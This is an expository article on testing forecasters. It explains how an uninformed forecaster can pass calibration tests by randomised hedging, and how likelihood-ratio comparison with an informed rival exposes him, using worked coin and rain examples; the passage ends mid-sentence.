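# Testing rival forecasters against each other

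## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test taken alone

Expert testing, a field on the border of economic theory and statistics, asks whether someone with no knowledge of a subject can tell from forecasts and outcomes alone which forecasters are informed. The field goes back to a 1982 paper on weather forecasters. Its best-known results concern forecasters who may know how they will be judged and choose their forecasts so as to pass. Most of those results are discouraging for a tester who examines one forecaster alone. In 2008 economists began to ask whether the tester does better with several forecasters at once.

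Suppose someone claims to know, each month, the probability that unemployment will rise. The tester would like to rely on these forecasts but has no theory of unemployment, nor any view on which theories are plausible. This ignorance is a deliberate assumption. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) point out in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that a tester who knew the process was simple, such as repeated tosses of one coin of unknown bias, could work out the probabilities from the data and would not need an expert.

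### Forecasts, outcomes and scores

The protocol is nearly the same across the literature. At the start of each period, the forecaster announces a probability that some event will happen. Everyone then sees the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the next period begins. Periods can differ from one another, and each outcome may depend on everything that came before. The tester ends up with a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes, and a test is sequential if it uses only those two lists. The tester never learns what the forecaster would have announced had events gone differently.

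An informed forecaster knows the true probability of each outcome given what has happened so far. He need not know the whole process in advance, only the right probability when each period arrives (Feinberg and Stewart 2008, *Testing Multiple Forecasters*). An uninformed forecaster does not know these probabilities, but he sees past outcomes, knows the test, and may announce any forecast, including one chosen at random. To fake a test is to pass it with high probability, whatever happens, without knowing anything about the process.

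The oldest test is calibration. When the forecaster said 40 percent, the event should have happened about 40 percent of the time, and likewise for every other number he used. If he announced a 40 percent chance of a rise in unemployment in each of 50 months, and it rose in 35 of them, those forecasts were 30 points too low. If he announced 80 percent in another 50 months and unemployment rose in 40, those forecasts were right on average. His calibration error is the average of the two gaps, weighted by how often he used each forecast, which here comes to 15 points.

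Two other measures score forecasts one at a time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so over ten such days with seven events the average is 0.21. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. For the same ten days it is about −0.36 on each of the seven and −1.20 on each of the three, an average of −0.61. Both scores are "proper", which means that a forecaster cannot improve his expected score by announcing a probability he does not believe.

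Calibration and the scores can give very different results. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and one forecaster is always right while another says 50 percent every day. The table adds a forecaster who sees the pattern but hedges, a case from the survey by Foster and Vohra (2011) in *Calibration*.

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
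|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

The forecaster who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, while the hedger is far more useful but fails the calibration test. This happens because the test measures only one of the Brier score's two components, the squared calibration gaps. It ignores the other, the refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group of days that share a forecast.

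Still, calibration looks like a sensible minimum, because an informed forecaster will always meet it. This follows from a theorem in Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Suppose a forecaster announces the conditional probabilities of some distribution over all possible sequences of outcomes, and a rule selects days, deciding whether to include each one before its outcome is known. If the set of selected days grows forever, then with probability one according to that distribution, the difference between the average forecast on those days and the share of them on which the event happened tends to zero. If the distribution is the true one, that probability is the actual probability. Calibration is the special case in which the rule selects days with about the same forecast, such as 40 percent.

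The theorem holds because an informed forecaster's errors behave like winnings in a fair game. Given the past, each error has an expected value of zero, so the errors average out over a long run. The tester must pick the days before seeing their weather, since otherwise they could pick only the dry ones and make even an informed forecaster look bad.

Dawid was interested in a different consequence of the theorem. His forecaster is a Bayesian with a personal probability distribution, and the theorem implies that such a person must be certain that his future forecasts will be calibrated. Dawid thought this was an embarrassment for the Bayesian theory of rational belief. He also observed that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good, since someone who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated. That person has to know the long-run frequency, but a forecaster can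 be calibrated without knowing even that.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

An easier test, considered by Olszewski and Sandroni, illustrates the trick. The tester checks only that the average forecast ends up close to the overall frequency of the event. The uninformed forecaster starts with 50 percent. After that, he says 100 percent if his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events, and 0 percent if they add up to more. A forecast of 100 percent either leaves the running total of forecasts minus events unchanged or raises it by one, and a forecast of 0 percent either leaves it unchanged or lowers it by one. So from the first period on, the total is always plus or minus one half, whatever the outcomes are. After a hundred periods, his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency.

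A calibration test would catch him easily. If the outcomes come from a fair coin, about half of his "100 percent" forecasts will turn out wrong. No fixed recipe of this type is guaranteed to pass the calibration test. An adversary who knows the recipe and controls the weather can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, which leaves the forecaster badly miscalibrated.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) solves this problem by having the forecaster randomise. The rain-maker may know the recipe, the whole history and the odds with which the forecaster will choose today's number, but he must set the weather before he learns which number comes up. Under those rules, the forecaster can bring announced probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as he likes on every possible sequence of outcomes.

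Their result now has many proofs. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives the simplest procedure for yes-or-no events. The forecaster chooses his forecasts from an evenly spaced grid, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. For each number on the grid, he records how often he has used it and how often it rained on those days. That forecast's past error is the frequency of rain minus the number itself. A positive error means the forecast has been too low, and a negative error means it has been too high. Each day he proceeds as follows.

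1. If some number on the grid has a past error of exactly zero, he announces it. Numbers that he has never used count as having zero error, so he begins by trying each of them once.
2. Otherwise he looks for two neighbouring numbers of which the lower has run too low and the upper too high. Such a pair must exist. A forecast of 0 percent can only err by being too low and a forecast of 100 percent only by being too high, so somewhere on the way up from 0 to 100 the sign of the error flips.
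3. He picks one of the two at random, with odds inversely proportional to the size of their past errors. The number with the better record gets the higher probability.

Suppose the forecaster has given a 40 percent chance of rain on fifty days, of which 23 were rainy, and a 50 percent chance on another fifty, of which 24 were rainy. It rained on 46 percent of the first group and 48 percent of the second, so his 40 percent forecasts were 6 points too low and his 50 percent forecasts 2 points too high. For the next day, he therefore says 40 percent with probability 1/4 and 50 percent with probability 3/4.

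If it rains, a forecast of 40 percent adds to the past error at that forecast, while a forecast of 50 percent offsets the past error there. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. We can see how the odds balance these effects by multiplying the chosen forecast's past error by today's error (the outcome minus the forecast) and averaging over the random choice. A negative product means that today's error offsets the past error.

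- With rain: 1/4 × 0.06 × 0.6 + 3/4 × (−0.02) × 0.5 = 0.0015.
- Without rain: 1/4 × 0.06 × (−0.4) + 3/4 × (−0.02) × (−0.5) = 0.0015.

The result is the same whatever the weather. The remainder is small because the two forecasts are close together. It equals 1/4 × 0.06 × 0.1, where 0.1 is the difference between the forecasts. If the forecaster could hedge between two numbers that were extremely close together, the remainder would be almost zero.

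Foster and Hart prove that with a grid of N steps the long-run calibration error is at most 1/(2N), which is 5 percentage points for a grid of tenths and half a point for hundredths. No procedure confined to the grid can guarantee less, since an event with a true probability of 1/(2N) lies exactly halfway between the two lowest forecasts. The error bound also includes a term that grows with the number of grid points and shrinks over time t only as (log t)/t, so a forecaster using a finer grid needs a longer record before the guarantee becomes useful.

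Foster and Hart suggest calling this procedure "backcasting", because the forecaster only corrects errors in his past record and never looks ahead. They add that calibration in real forecasters is therefore unsurprising. For example, as of June 2019 the website FiveThirtyEight had given a 10 percent chance to 107,962 events, of which 9 percent happened. They do not suggest that FiveThirtyEight hedges in this way, and they note that such forecasters also face tests of accuracy like the Brier score. But a calibration plot alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because a forecaster needs so little knowledge to produce a good one.

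### Why a better test does not help

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass even much stricter calibration tests. A stricter test does catch some forecasters. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain forever, and a forecaster always gives a 50 percent chance of rain. He is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days separately. A tester who looks only at days that follow two dry ones will fail him, because it always rains on those days. However, Foster and Vohra's survey reports that Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra found in 2003 a randomised strategy for any countable list of such checks that satisfies all of them on every sequence of outcomes. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out.

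Later theorems are not limited to calibration tests. Olszewski and Sandroni place two conditions on a test. It must base any rejection only on the forecasts and outcomes up to that point, and it must be unlikely to reject an informed forecaster, whatever the true process is. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass any test that meets both conditions. If the test wrongly rejects informed forecasters at most 5 percent of the time, there is a way of choosing forecasts at random that passes with a probability as close to 95 percent as one likes on every sequence of outcomes. The proof uses a minimax argument from game theory, and the result holds however much data the tester collects.

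A forecaster who knows nothing can pass largely because the test must rarely fail an informed one. Suppose the test covers a single period and may wrongly fail an informed forecaster at most 5 percent of the time. The tester can then fail a forecaster only when an event occurs to which he gave a probability of 5 percent or less, so anyone who says 50 percent passes. More periods give the tester more evidence, but they also give the forecaster more chances to adjust his forecasts.

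Olszewski and Sandroni's tester has to reject at some definite date or not at all. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) removes that restriction for tests that use only the forecasts actually made. It shows that even a test based on the entire infinite record can be faked, provided the test belongs to the very broad class of Borel functions. Shmaya also constructs a test outside that class that nobody can fake, but the construction relies on the axiom of choice, so the exception matters little in practice.

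Keeping the test secret does not stop an ignorant forecaster from passing it. These theorems assume that he knows the test, but Foster and Vohra argue that he can treat a secret test, or one drawn at random from a collection, as a random mixture of known tests. If each of those tests rarely fails informed forecasters, the mixture rarely fails them either. By the same theorems, he can then pass the mixture without knowing anything about what he is forecasting.

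Limits on computing power may help the tester. The theorems show that a faking strategy exists, but Shmaya's proof does not construct one. Fortnow and Vohra, whose work the survey describes, devised a quick test that reads the outcomes as a number followed by its factors. When a correct factorisation appears, the test fails any forecaster who did not give it high probability. To fake this test, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which most computer scientists believe no efficient program can do. So some tests are easy to run but probably infeasible to fake. This test is a mathematical curiosity, though, and a calibration test can be faked with a few lines of arithmetic.

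The tester can also give up the guarantee that every informed forecaster passes. According to the survey, Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein consider only processes that a forecaster could learn from data and would eventually finish learning. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which he will be able to predict future frequencies sharply. Informed forecasters pass this test, and uninformed ones cannot pass it by faking knowledge. But the tester must know beforehand that the process is of this kind, whereas the original problem assumes a tester without such knowledge.

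A test can be impossible to fake if it requires the forecaster to submit a whole theory at the start, with a forecast for every history that might occur. Dekel and Feinberg proved in 2006 that such a test exists, assuming the continuum hypothesis (an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets), and Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). Such a test can use forecasts for histories that did not happen, which a tester who hears one forecast per period never sees.

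Proper scores don't work for testing one forecaster alone because the tester has no way to set a pass mark. The best possible long-run average log score depends on how unpredictable the process is (its entropy), and Foster and Vohra point out that the tester would have to know the entropy in advance. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible result if the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin. It is a poor one if they follow a pattern that the forecaster has missed, and the tester may miss it too unless it is as obvious as rain on alternate days. If a second forecaster scores 0.01 on the same days, the tester can see that 0.25 was poor without knowing the entropy. Foster and Vohra therefore recommend proper scores for comparing two forecasters, not for validating one.

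## Why an informed rival exposes the uninformed one

The proof that an ignorant forecaster can pass uses an argument from game theory. It cannot rely on a weakness in calibration, because the theorem also covers tests that nobody has yet devised. One step of the argument works only when the forecaster is tested alone.

### The minimax argument

Olszewski and Sandroni treat the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature. Nature chooses the law that generates the outcomes, meaning a rule that gives the probability of the event in every period after every possible history. The forecaster chooses how to forecast, and he wins if he passes the test and loses otherwise. Both players may choose at random. Suppose the test wrongly fails an informed forecaster at most 5 percent of the time.

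1. Nature picks a law at random, with odds that the forecaster knows. It might choose with equal chance between a law under which it rains on 90 percent of days and one under which it rains on 10 percent.
2. A random choice among laws is itself a law. Its probability of rain on any day is the average of the two laws' probabilities, weighted by how likely each law is in the light of the weather so far. Here that means 50 percent on the first day, and 82 percent on the second if the first was wet.
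3. The forecaster reports this mixture. Since the mixture correctly describes how the outcomes arise, the test has to treat him like any other informed forecaster, and he passes at least 95 percent of the time.
4. He therefore has a good reply to any odds that Nature might use, as long as he knows them. The minimax theorem then supplies a single randomised strategy that does almost as well against every law, without any knowledge of Nature's odds.

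The game of matching pennies illustrates the surprising last step. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. If the second player must reveal his probability of showing heads, the first can win at least half the time by showing the more likely side. The theorem implies that the first player can also win half the time without knowing this probability, and he can do so by tossing his own coin.

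Much of the proof establishes the technical conditions the theorem needs. The forecaster has infinitely many strategies, and a small change in strategy must not cause a sudden drop in his chance of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni ensure this by restricting him in each period to a finite list of forecasts, spaced closely enough that rounding the true probabilities barely hurts an informed forecaster.

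A tester cannot screen out an ignorant forecaster by adding payments and penalties to the test. Suppose a contract pays the forecaster at the start and punishes him if he later fails the test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if an informed forecaster would always accept the contract, an ignorant one who judges it by the worst case would also accept it if the payment were slightly higher.

The minimax argument also limits the usefulness of tests that nobody can fake, in which the forecaster has to hand over a whole theory at the start. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) stops such a test at a fixed period, say the millionth. The shortened test depends on finitely many outcomes, so the argument applies to it. An ignorant forecaster can therefore choose in advance a period beyond the point where the tester will stop watching, and avoid rejection until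 then.

### Why the mixture stops being a safe answer

In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) trace the whole result to the step that turns a mixture of laws into a single law. Economists call a lottery whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries a compound lottery. Anyone who cares only about the final prize can replace it with a simple lottery that has the same overall odds. Nature's random choice among laws is also a compound lottery, and with one forecaster it reduces to a single law in the same way, whatever odds Nature puts on the laws. The forecaster may report that single law, and the test must accept it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Nature cannot randomise in any meaningful sense.

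A rival who knows which law Nature drew prevents the collapse, because he reports that law while the uninformed forecaster can at best report the mixture. The tester must not reject an informed forecaster, and this requirement now protects only the rival.

In a simple example, Nature has two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that does so with probability 0.1. Each day Nature picks one with equal chance and tosses it. The uninformed forecaster gives heads a 50 percent chance every day. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated because heads come up on half of all days, and no test of the outcomes alone could show that he is uninformed, because the outcomes look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The rival sees which coin Nature picked and forecasts 90 percent or 10 percent accordingly.

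The tester can compare the two by their likelihood ratio, the probability that the rival gave to everything that happened divided by the probability that the other forecaster gave to it. When the coin lands the way the rival expected, he had given that result a probability of 0.9 against the other's 0.5, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.8. When it lands the other way, the ratio shrinks to a fifth. In logarithms, the rival's average gain per day is

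0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

A tester who at first thought the two equally likely to be right can read the ratio as the odds in the rival's favor. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the rival's average lead corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 after about eight days. Luck still matters over so short a record. After eight days, there is a 43 percent chance that the coin has never surprised the rival, which puts the odds at 110 to 1. There is a 38 percent chance that it has surprised him once, which puts them at 12 to 1. After 30 days, there is about a 97 percent chance that the odds are above 20 to 1.

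The uninformed forecaster cannot do better than forecasting 50 percent every day. Nature draws the coin afresh each day, so neither past outcomes nor the rival's past forecasts help him, and if both forecasters announce at the same moment he cannot copy today's forecast. Any number other than 50 percent lowers his expected log score further. Every strategy therefore loses at least 0.368 a day on average across all possible lists of coins, so each strategy must do at least that badly on at least one list. This is the minimax argument in reverse, because Nature now has a mixture to which the uninformed forecaster has no good reply, and so he cannot have a strategy that is good against every law.

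### When the tester can manage without a rival

The collapse also fails if the tester knows that the mixture cannot be the true law. Olszewski and Sandroni's simplest case in *Strategic Manipulation* has two possible laws whose predictions differ so much that a long enough record will almost certainly fit only one of them. The test accepts each law only on the records that fit it, and rejects every other theory. An ignorant forecaster has to guess, and however he randomizes, he announces one of the two laws with a probability of no more than one half. With a 5 percent error rate, he therefore cannot guarantee more than a 52.5 percent chance of passing.

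Their larger example is closer to the two coins. The tester rules out every law whose probabilities are too close to 50 percent too much of the time. A forecaster then passes only if he gave the actual outcomes a probability many times higher than a constant forecast of 50 percent would have, so in effect he has to beat an imaginary rival. If the outcomes were in fact fair tosses, no forecaster restricted to the permitted laws could do this reliably, so any guessing strategy must fail on at least some sequences. The permitted class still contains many laws, so the tester could not work out the right one from the data and an expert would still be useful.

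However, the tester must be sure about what was ruled out. In the two-coin case, a tester who was sure that every coin was biased and insisted on forecasts of 90 or 10 percent would soon catch a guesser, since only half of the guesser's 90 percent forecasts would come true. But if the coins were fair, this tester would reject the one forecaster who was right.

### Informed compared with whom?

Now suppose neither forecaster can see which coin Nature has picked. Given everything either of them could know, the probability of heads is 50 percent. Both forecast 50 percent, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The forecaster who was ignorant in the earlier contest is making the same forecast as before, and it is now correct.

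This example shows that the definition of an informed forecaster is incomplete until it specifies what counts as "what has happened so far". The man who says 50 percent is fully informed if the history includes only past tosses, but not if it also includes the choice of coin. Even the rival who sees the coin could be better informed, since someone who could see how the toss would land would gain a further 0.325 a day on that rival. A comparative test can therefore detect information that one contestant has and another lacks, but not information that only someone outside the contest has.

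Olszewski and Sandroni argue that a forecaster who says 50 percent every day can teach people something if he is right, because someone who learns that all sequences of outcomes are equally likely can stop looking for patterns. They point to the effort that economists have spent on testing whether asset prices follow a random walk. But a forecaster who says 50 percent because he has established it and one who says it because he has no better idea produce identical records.

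The daily draw of a new coin also matters. Suppose Nature instead draws one of the two coins at the start and tosses it forever. The uninformed forecaster reports the mixture, starting at 50 percent and moving towards 90 or 10 as the tosses reveal which coin it is. The mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it, so the rival's odds can never exceed 2 to 1, however long the record. The rival knows more at the start, but his advantage lasts only until the uninformed forecaster learns the same thing from the tosses.

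Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, finds the same limit for a tester who has prior beliefs about the process but no second forecaster. A likelihood test based on those beliefs can separate informed from uninformed forecasters with what the tester believes is high probability. But it rejects informed forecasters when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities without them. Stewart shows that the set of processes on which this happens is topologically small. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers a tester without such beliefs and processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, such as tosses of a single coin of unknown bias. It shows that an infinite record can expose a lone ignorant forecaster but no finite record can. This holds even though a long enough record reveals the bias to any desired accuracy.

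### Rivals who know only part of the truth

Few real rivals know the true probabilities. The table uses the earlier example, in which Nature picks a new coin each day, and compares four rivals with the forecaster who always says 50 percent. Two of the rivals rely on a tip about which coin Nature has picked, and the tip is right three times in four.

| What the rival knows | What he says | Average gain per day in log likelihood | Days until the average lead is worth 20 to 1 |
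|---|---|---|---|
| The coin, every day | 90% or 10% | +0.368 | 8 |
| The coin, one day in four | 90% or 10% on those days, otherwise 50% | +0.092 | 33 |
| A tip | 70% or 30% | +0.082 | 36 |
| A tip | 90% or 10% | −0.071 | 42, against him |

A partly informed rival can still expose the uninformed forecaster if he allows for how little he knows, but it takes about four times as long as with full knowledge. When the tip points to the heads-heavy coin, heads come up 70 percent of the time, so 70 percent is the right forecast. A rival who trusts the tip completely and says 90 percent has the same information but loses to the uninformed forecaster. The tip would have to be right about 79 percent of the time for him to break even. A verdict in favour of the 50 percent forecaster would correctly identify the better forecasts, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that he knew more.

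Two partly informed forecasters may also know different things. If one sees the coin only on odd days and the other only on even days, their gains and losses cancel on average. The likelihood ratio then has no trend, but it fluctuates, and a tester who waits long enough will see it pass 20 to 1 by chance. Scoring odd and even days separately would show that each forecaster is informed on different days, but the tester would have to think of splitting the record that way.

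The comparison gets harder still when outcomes are only partly visible. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a decision-maker who repeatedly picks one of several options and an adviser who recommends one each time, both with partial information. An outside observer sees only the result of the chosen option and wants to know, in the long run, which of the two is better informed. In the coin example, we could score both forecasters on every toss. Here, when the decision-maker ignores a recommendation, the observer never sees the result of the recommended option, so an adviser who was right to disagree cannot prove it.

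## Comparing two forecasters by likelihood

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test needs only the likelihood ratio from the coin example when a tester can score both forecasters on every outcome. They call the test "reputation-style" because its mathematics comes from economists' work in game theory on how quickly a firm can build a reputation with customers who watch it.

### The procedure

Two forecasters announce a probability of rain each morning, at the same moment. The tester proceeds as follows.

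1. Before the first day, he sets the odds between the two forecasters at 1 to 1 and fixes the date on which he will decide.
2. After each day's weather, he takes the probability that the first forecaster gave to what happened, divides it by the probability that the second gave to it, and multiplies the odds by the result.
3. On the fixed date he picks whichever forecaster is ahead. If the odds are exactly 1 to 1, he picks neither.

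Suppose the true chance of rain is 70 percent every day. The informed forecaster says 70 percent, and the uninformed one says 50 percent. A rainy day multiplies the odds in favor of the informed forecaster by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a dry day multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

| Day | Weather | Factor | Odds in favour of the informed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Rain | 1.4 | 1.96 |
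| 3 | Dry | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 4 | Rain | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 5 | Rain | 1.4 | 2.30 |

A dry day lowers the informed forecaster's likelihood relative to his rival's by a larger factor than a rainy day raises it, so he is ahead on the fixed date only if it has rained on more than about 60 percent of days. If the true chance of rain is 70 percent, he can expect to be ahead over a long record, but not over a short one.

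A tester can read the odds literally only if he is sure that exactly one of the two forecasters is right. The guarantee below does not depend on that belief. The starting odds matter little, since a tester who began at 10 to 1 against the informed forecaster would need about 28 more days, on average, to reach the same odds.

Statisticians used likelihood ratios to choose between hypotheses long before anyone applied them to strategic forecasters. The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns a choice between two fully specified laws. Among tests with the same limit on the probability of wrongly rejecting one law, a test based on the likelihood ratio has the best chance of rejecting it when the other is true. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, point out that designing such a test to given error rates requires full knowledge of both laws. A tester who compares forecasters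 knows neither law. He sees only one number a day from each forecaster, which may depend on past weather and the other forecaster's earlier announcements. He can still compute the product of the daily likelihood ratios, because it requires no forecasts beyond those the two actually made.

### The guarantee

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem starts from a tolerance ε, which can be as small as the tester likes. For every ε there is a whole number K with the following property. Whatever process generates the outcomes, whatever strategy the uninformed forecaster uses and whatever date n the tester has fixed, with probability at least 1 − ε at least one of two things is true:

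- the tester picks the informed forecaster on day n, or
- the uninformed forecaster's probabilities were within ε of the true ones on all but K of the n days.

An uninformed forecaster can win, but only if his forecasts were nearly right almost all the time, apart from a small probability of error.

The tester can work out K before he knows anything about the weather or the forecasters, and the same K works for every process and every strategy. In tests that require a whole theory at the start, an ignorant forecaster could delay his rejection until after any date he chose. He can't do that here, because once he has been more than ε from the truth on K days, he is probably behind, whether those days came in a row or were scattered over ten years.

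### Why the uninformed forecaster rarely gets far ahead

The proof tracks the odds in favour of the uninformed forecaster, which are the inverse of those in the table. These odds are easier to picture if the informed forecaster runs a betting stall. He knows that the chance of rain is 70 percent, so he sets fair prices. A dollar on rain pays back 1/0.7 = $1.43 if it rains, and a dollar on dry weather pays back 1/0.3 = $3.33 if it stays dry. The uninformed forecaster starts with one dollar and bets all his money every day, split between rain and dry in the proportions of his own forecast.

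If he says 50 percent, a rainy day leaves him with 71 cents for each dollar he had and a dry day leaves him with $1.67. These are the factors 0.5/0.7 and 0.5/0.3 by which the tester multiplies his odds, so his money always equals his odds. Since the prices are fair, he neither gains nor loses on average:

0.7 × (0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.5/0.3) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The same cancellation happens for any true probability p strictly between 0 and 1 and any forecast q, because p × (q/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

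If one of the outcomes is impossible, he loses on average. For example, if rain is certain and he says 80 percent, he loses the 20 cents of each dollar that he put on dry weather and keeps the other 80. His expected odds tomorrow are therefore never higher than his odds today. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale.

Randomising does not help him. He may toss coins, study the history or copy his rival's forecast from yesterday, but he must announce some number q before the weather is known, and the average factor for that number is at most 1. If he draws q at random, the average over the draws is also at most 1. Randomising works against a calibration test because he can use today's forecast to offset errors in his past record. He cannot do this with the odds, because his earlier losses have already shrunk his capital and no forecast today will win them back on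 average.

The supermartingale property also implies that the probability of his odds ever reaching 20 to 1 is at most 1/20. Suppose he stops betting as soon as he has $20. A stopping rule can't improve the average result of fair bets, so his expected money is still at most one dollar. If he reached $20 more than one time in twenty, those occasions alone would push the average above a dollar. The same argument works for any number in place of 20, and the result is called Ville's inequality.

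In the rain example the bound is nearly exact. One dry day can raise his money from just under $20 to at most $33, and if he never reaches $20, his money eventually approaches zero. For the average to stay at one dollar, his chance of reaching $20 must be between 3 and 5 percent. A tester who checks the odds every day and names a forecaster only when they reach 20 to 1 will therefore name the uninformed one at most 5 percent of the time.

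Al-Najjar and Weinstein's tester decides on a fixed date and picks whichever forecaster is ahead, even if the odds are only 1.01 to 1. Ville's inequality doesn't help here, because for odds that start at 1 it shows only that their probability of being at 1 or above is at most 1. The proof has to show that the uninformed forecaster's odds fall well below 1.

### Why his odds sink

His average odds stay at 1 while his typical odds fall sharply. After 36 days of the rain example, the average over all possible weather is still exactly one dollar, but in the median case he has about 6 cents, or odds of 1 to 16. The average stays at one dollar because he makes a fortune in a few unusually dry spells. The typical case is worse because a gain and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel. A 25 percent gain and a 25 percent loss, in either order, turn a dollar into 94 cents.

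This works only if the odds keep changing. If the two forecasters always agree, each factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. The proof therefore needs a measure of how much the odds change, which comes from Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992).

That paper concerns a long-lived player, such as a firm, who faces a series of short-lived opponents, such as customers who each buy once. The customers think it possible, if perhaps unlikely, that the firm is of a type that always delivers high quality. An ordinary firm may want to imitate that type. Pei (2021), in *Lecture 2*, sets out the earlier version of the argument, which Fudenberg and Levine published in 1989 for customers who see exactly what the firm does. If the firm imitates the committed type, customers can fail to expect high quality in only a limited number of periods, because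 each time they get high quality they didn't expect, they become more confident that the firm is committed. The limit depends on how likely they thought this at the start, not on the details of the equilibrium.

When customers see quality only imperfectly, a good firm can have a run of bad luck, so the limit can hold only with high probability. Fudenberg and Levine derived this limit from a theorem about what they call active supermartingales. A non-negative supermartingale has activity ψ if, whatever has happened so far, there is more than a ψ chance that its next step will raise or lower it by a proportion greater than ψ. The condition no longer applies once the supermartingale reaches zero. In the rain example, the odds fall by 29 percent or rise by 67 percent every day, so they have activity 0.25.

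For any activity ψ, error probability ε and target level D below 1, the theorem guarantees a time K such that every active supermartingale that starts at 1 and has activity ψ stays at or below D at all times after K, with probability at least 1 − ε. K depends only on ψ, ε and D.

The informed forecaster corresponds to the committed firm, and the tester to the customers. Kavaler and Smorodinsky use the theorem this way to prove a closely related result, and their argument shows how days of disagreement produce activity.

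The first step is to show that disagreement changes the odds. Suppose the truth and the uninformed forecast differ by at least d. Then one of the two outcomes has a true probability p that exceeds the forecast q by at least d. That outcome happens with probability at least d, and when it does, the uninformed forecaster's odds fall by the proportion (p − q)/p, which is also at least d.

Next, Kavaler and Smorodinsky remove the days on which the forecasts are close, since the odds may hardly move on those days and the process would not be active. But many tiny rises on the removed days could add up to a large one, so they put a day back whenever the odds have risen by a small fixed proportion since the last day they kept. For yes-or-no events and a tolerance of ε, that proportion is ε/4. The odds on the remaining days form an active supermartingale, and between one remaining day and the next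 they can never climb by more than that proportion.

Finally, they apply Fudenberg and Levine's theorem to the remaining days, with ε as the target level. With probability at least 1 − ε, the uninformed forecaster's odds are below ε once K such days have passed, and never again get much above it. The informed forecaster is therefore far ahead if the forecasts were more than ε apart on more than K days. Otherwise, the uninformed forecaster was close to the truth on all but K days, which the theorem also allows.

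This version is slightly stronger than the tester needs. He only needs the informed forecaster to be ahead on the day of the decision, but after enough days of disagreement, the informed forecaster is also unlikely to lose his lead later. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's argument also covers events with any finite number of possible outcomes.

### How large K has to be

Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that K exists but do not calculate it. We can estimate its size roughly and more directly by tracking the square root of the uninformed forecaster's odds instead of the odds themselves.

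Take the rain example again. The square root of his odds changes by a factor of √(0.5/0.7) = 0.845 on a rainy day and √(0.5/0.3) = 1.291 on a dry one, and the average factor is

0.7 × 0.845 + 0.3 × 1.291 = 0.979.

On average, the odds stay level but their square root shrinks by about 2 percent a day, because taking square roots gives less weight to the rare large gains. If the two forecasters' probabilities differ by at least d on a given day, the square root is multiplied by at most √(1 − d²) on average. On days when the forecasts agree, the square root doesn't change.

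Suppose the uninformed forecaster is level or ahead even though he has been at least d away from the truth on K days. Then the square root of his odds is at least 1, although each of those days lowered it on average. This happens with probability at most (1 − d²)^(K/2). Setting this bound equal to 5 percent and solving for K gives a value that works for every process and every strategy.

| Smallest gap that counts as disagreement | Days of disagreement that are enough | The same in daily forecasts |
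|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 35 | 5 weeks |
| 20 points | 147 | 5 months |
| 10 points | 597 | 1.6 years |
| 5 points | 2,394 | 6.6 years |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | 164 years |

The tester needs roughly 6/d² days, so halving the gap d quadruples the number of days. These figures are upper limits, and in most cases fewer days are enough. But a better proof could not lower them very far, because if the true probability is 45 percent every day and the rival says 55 percent, the chance of picking the rival takes about 270 days to fall to 5 percent. For a gap of 10 points, the smallest K that works for every process is therefore between about 270 and 597.

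The first row of the table shows how hard it is to beat the rival in the two-coin example, who sees which coin Nature has picked. The coins have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, so any forecast is at least 40 points away from one of them, and Nature picks that coin with probability one half. Over 100 days, the chance that the forecaster is that far off on fewer than 35 of them is only about one in a thousand. Whatever his strategy, he therefore loses with a probability of at least 95 percent on some list of coins. This is what Feinberg and Stewart mean when they say that a false expert cannot manipulate the test.

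### A rival who is closer to the truth

The 35 to 60,000 days in the table cover the worst case. In a particular contest, the tester can also ask how fast the informed forecaster's lead grows on average. In the rain example, his average gain per day against a rival who says 50 percent is

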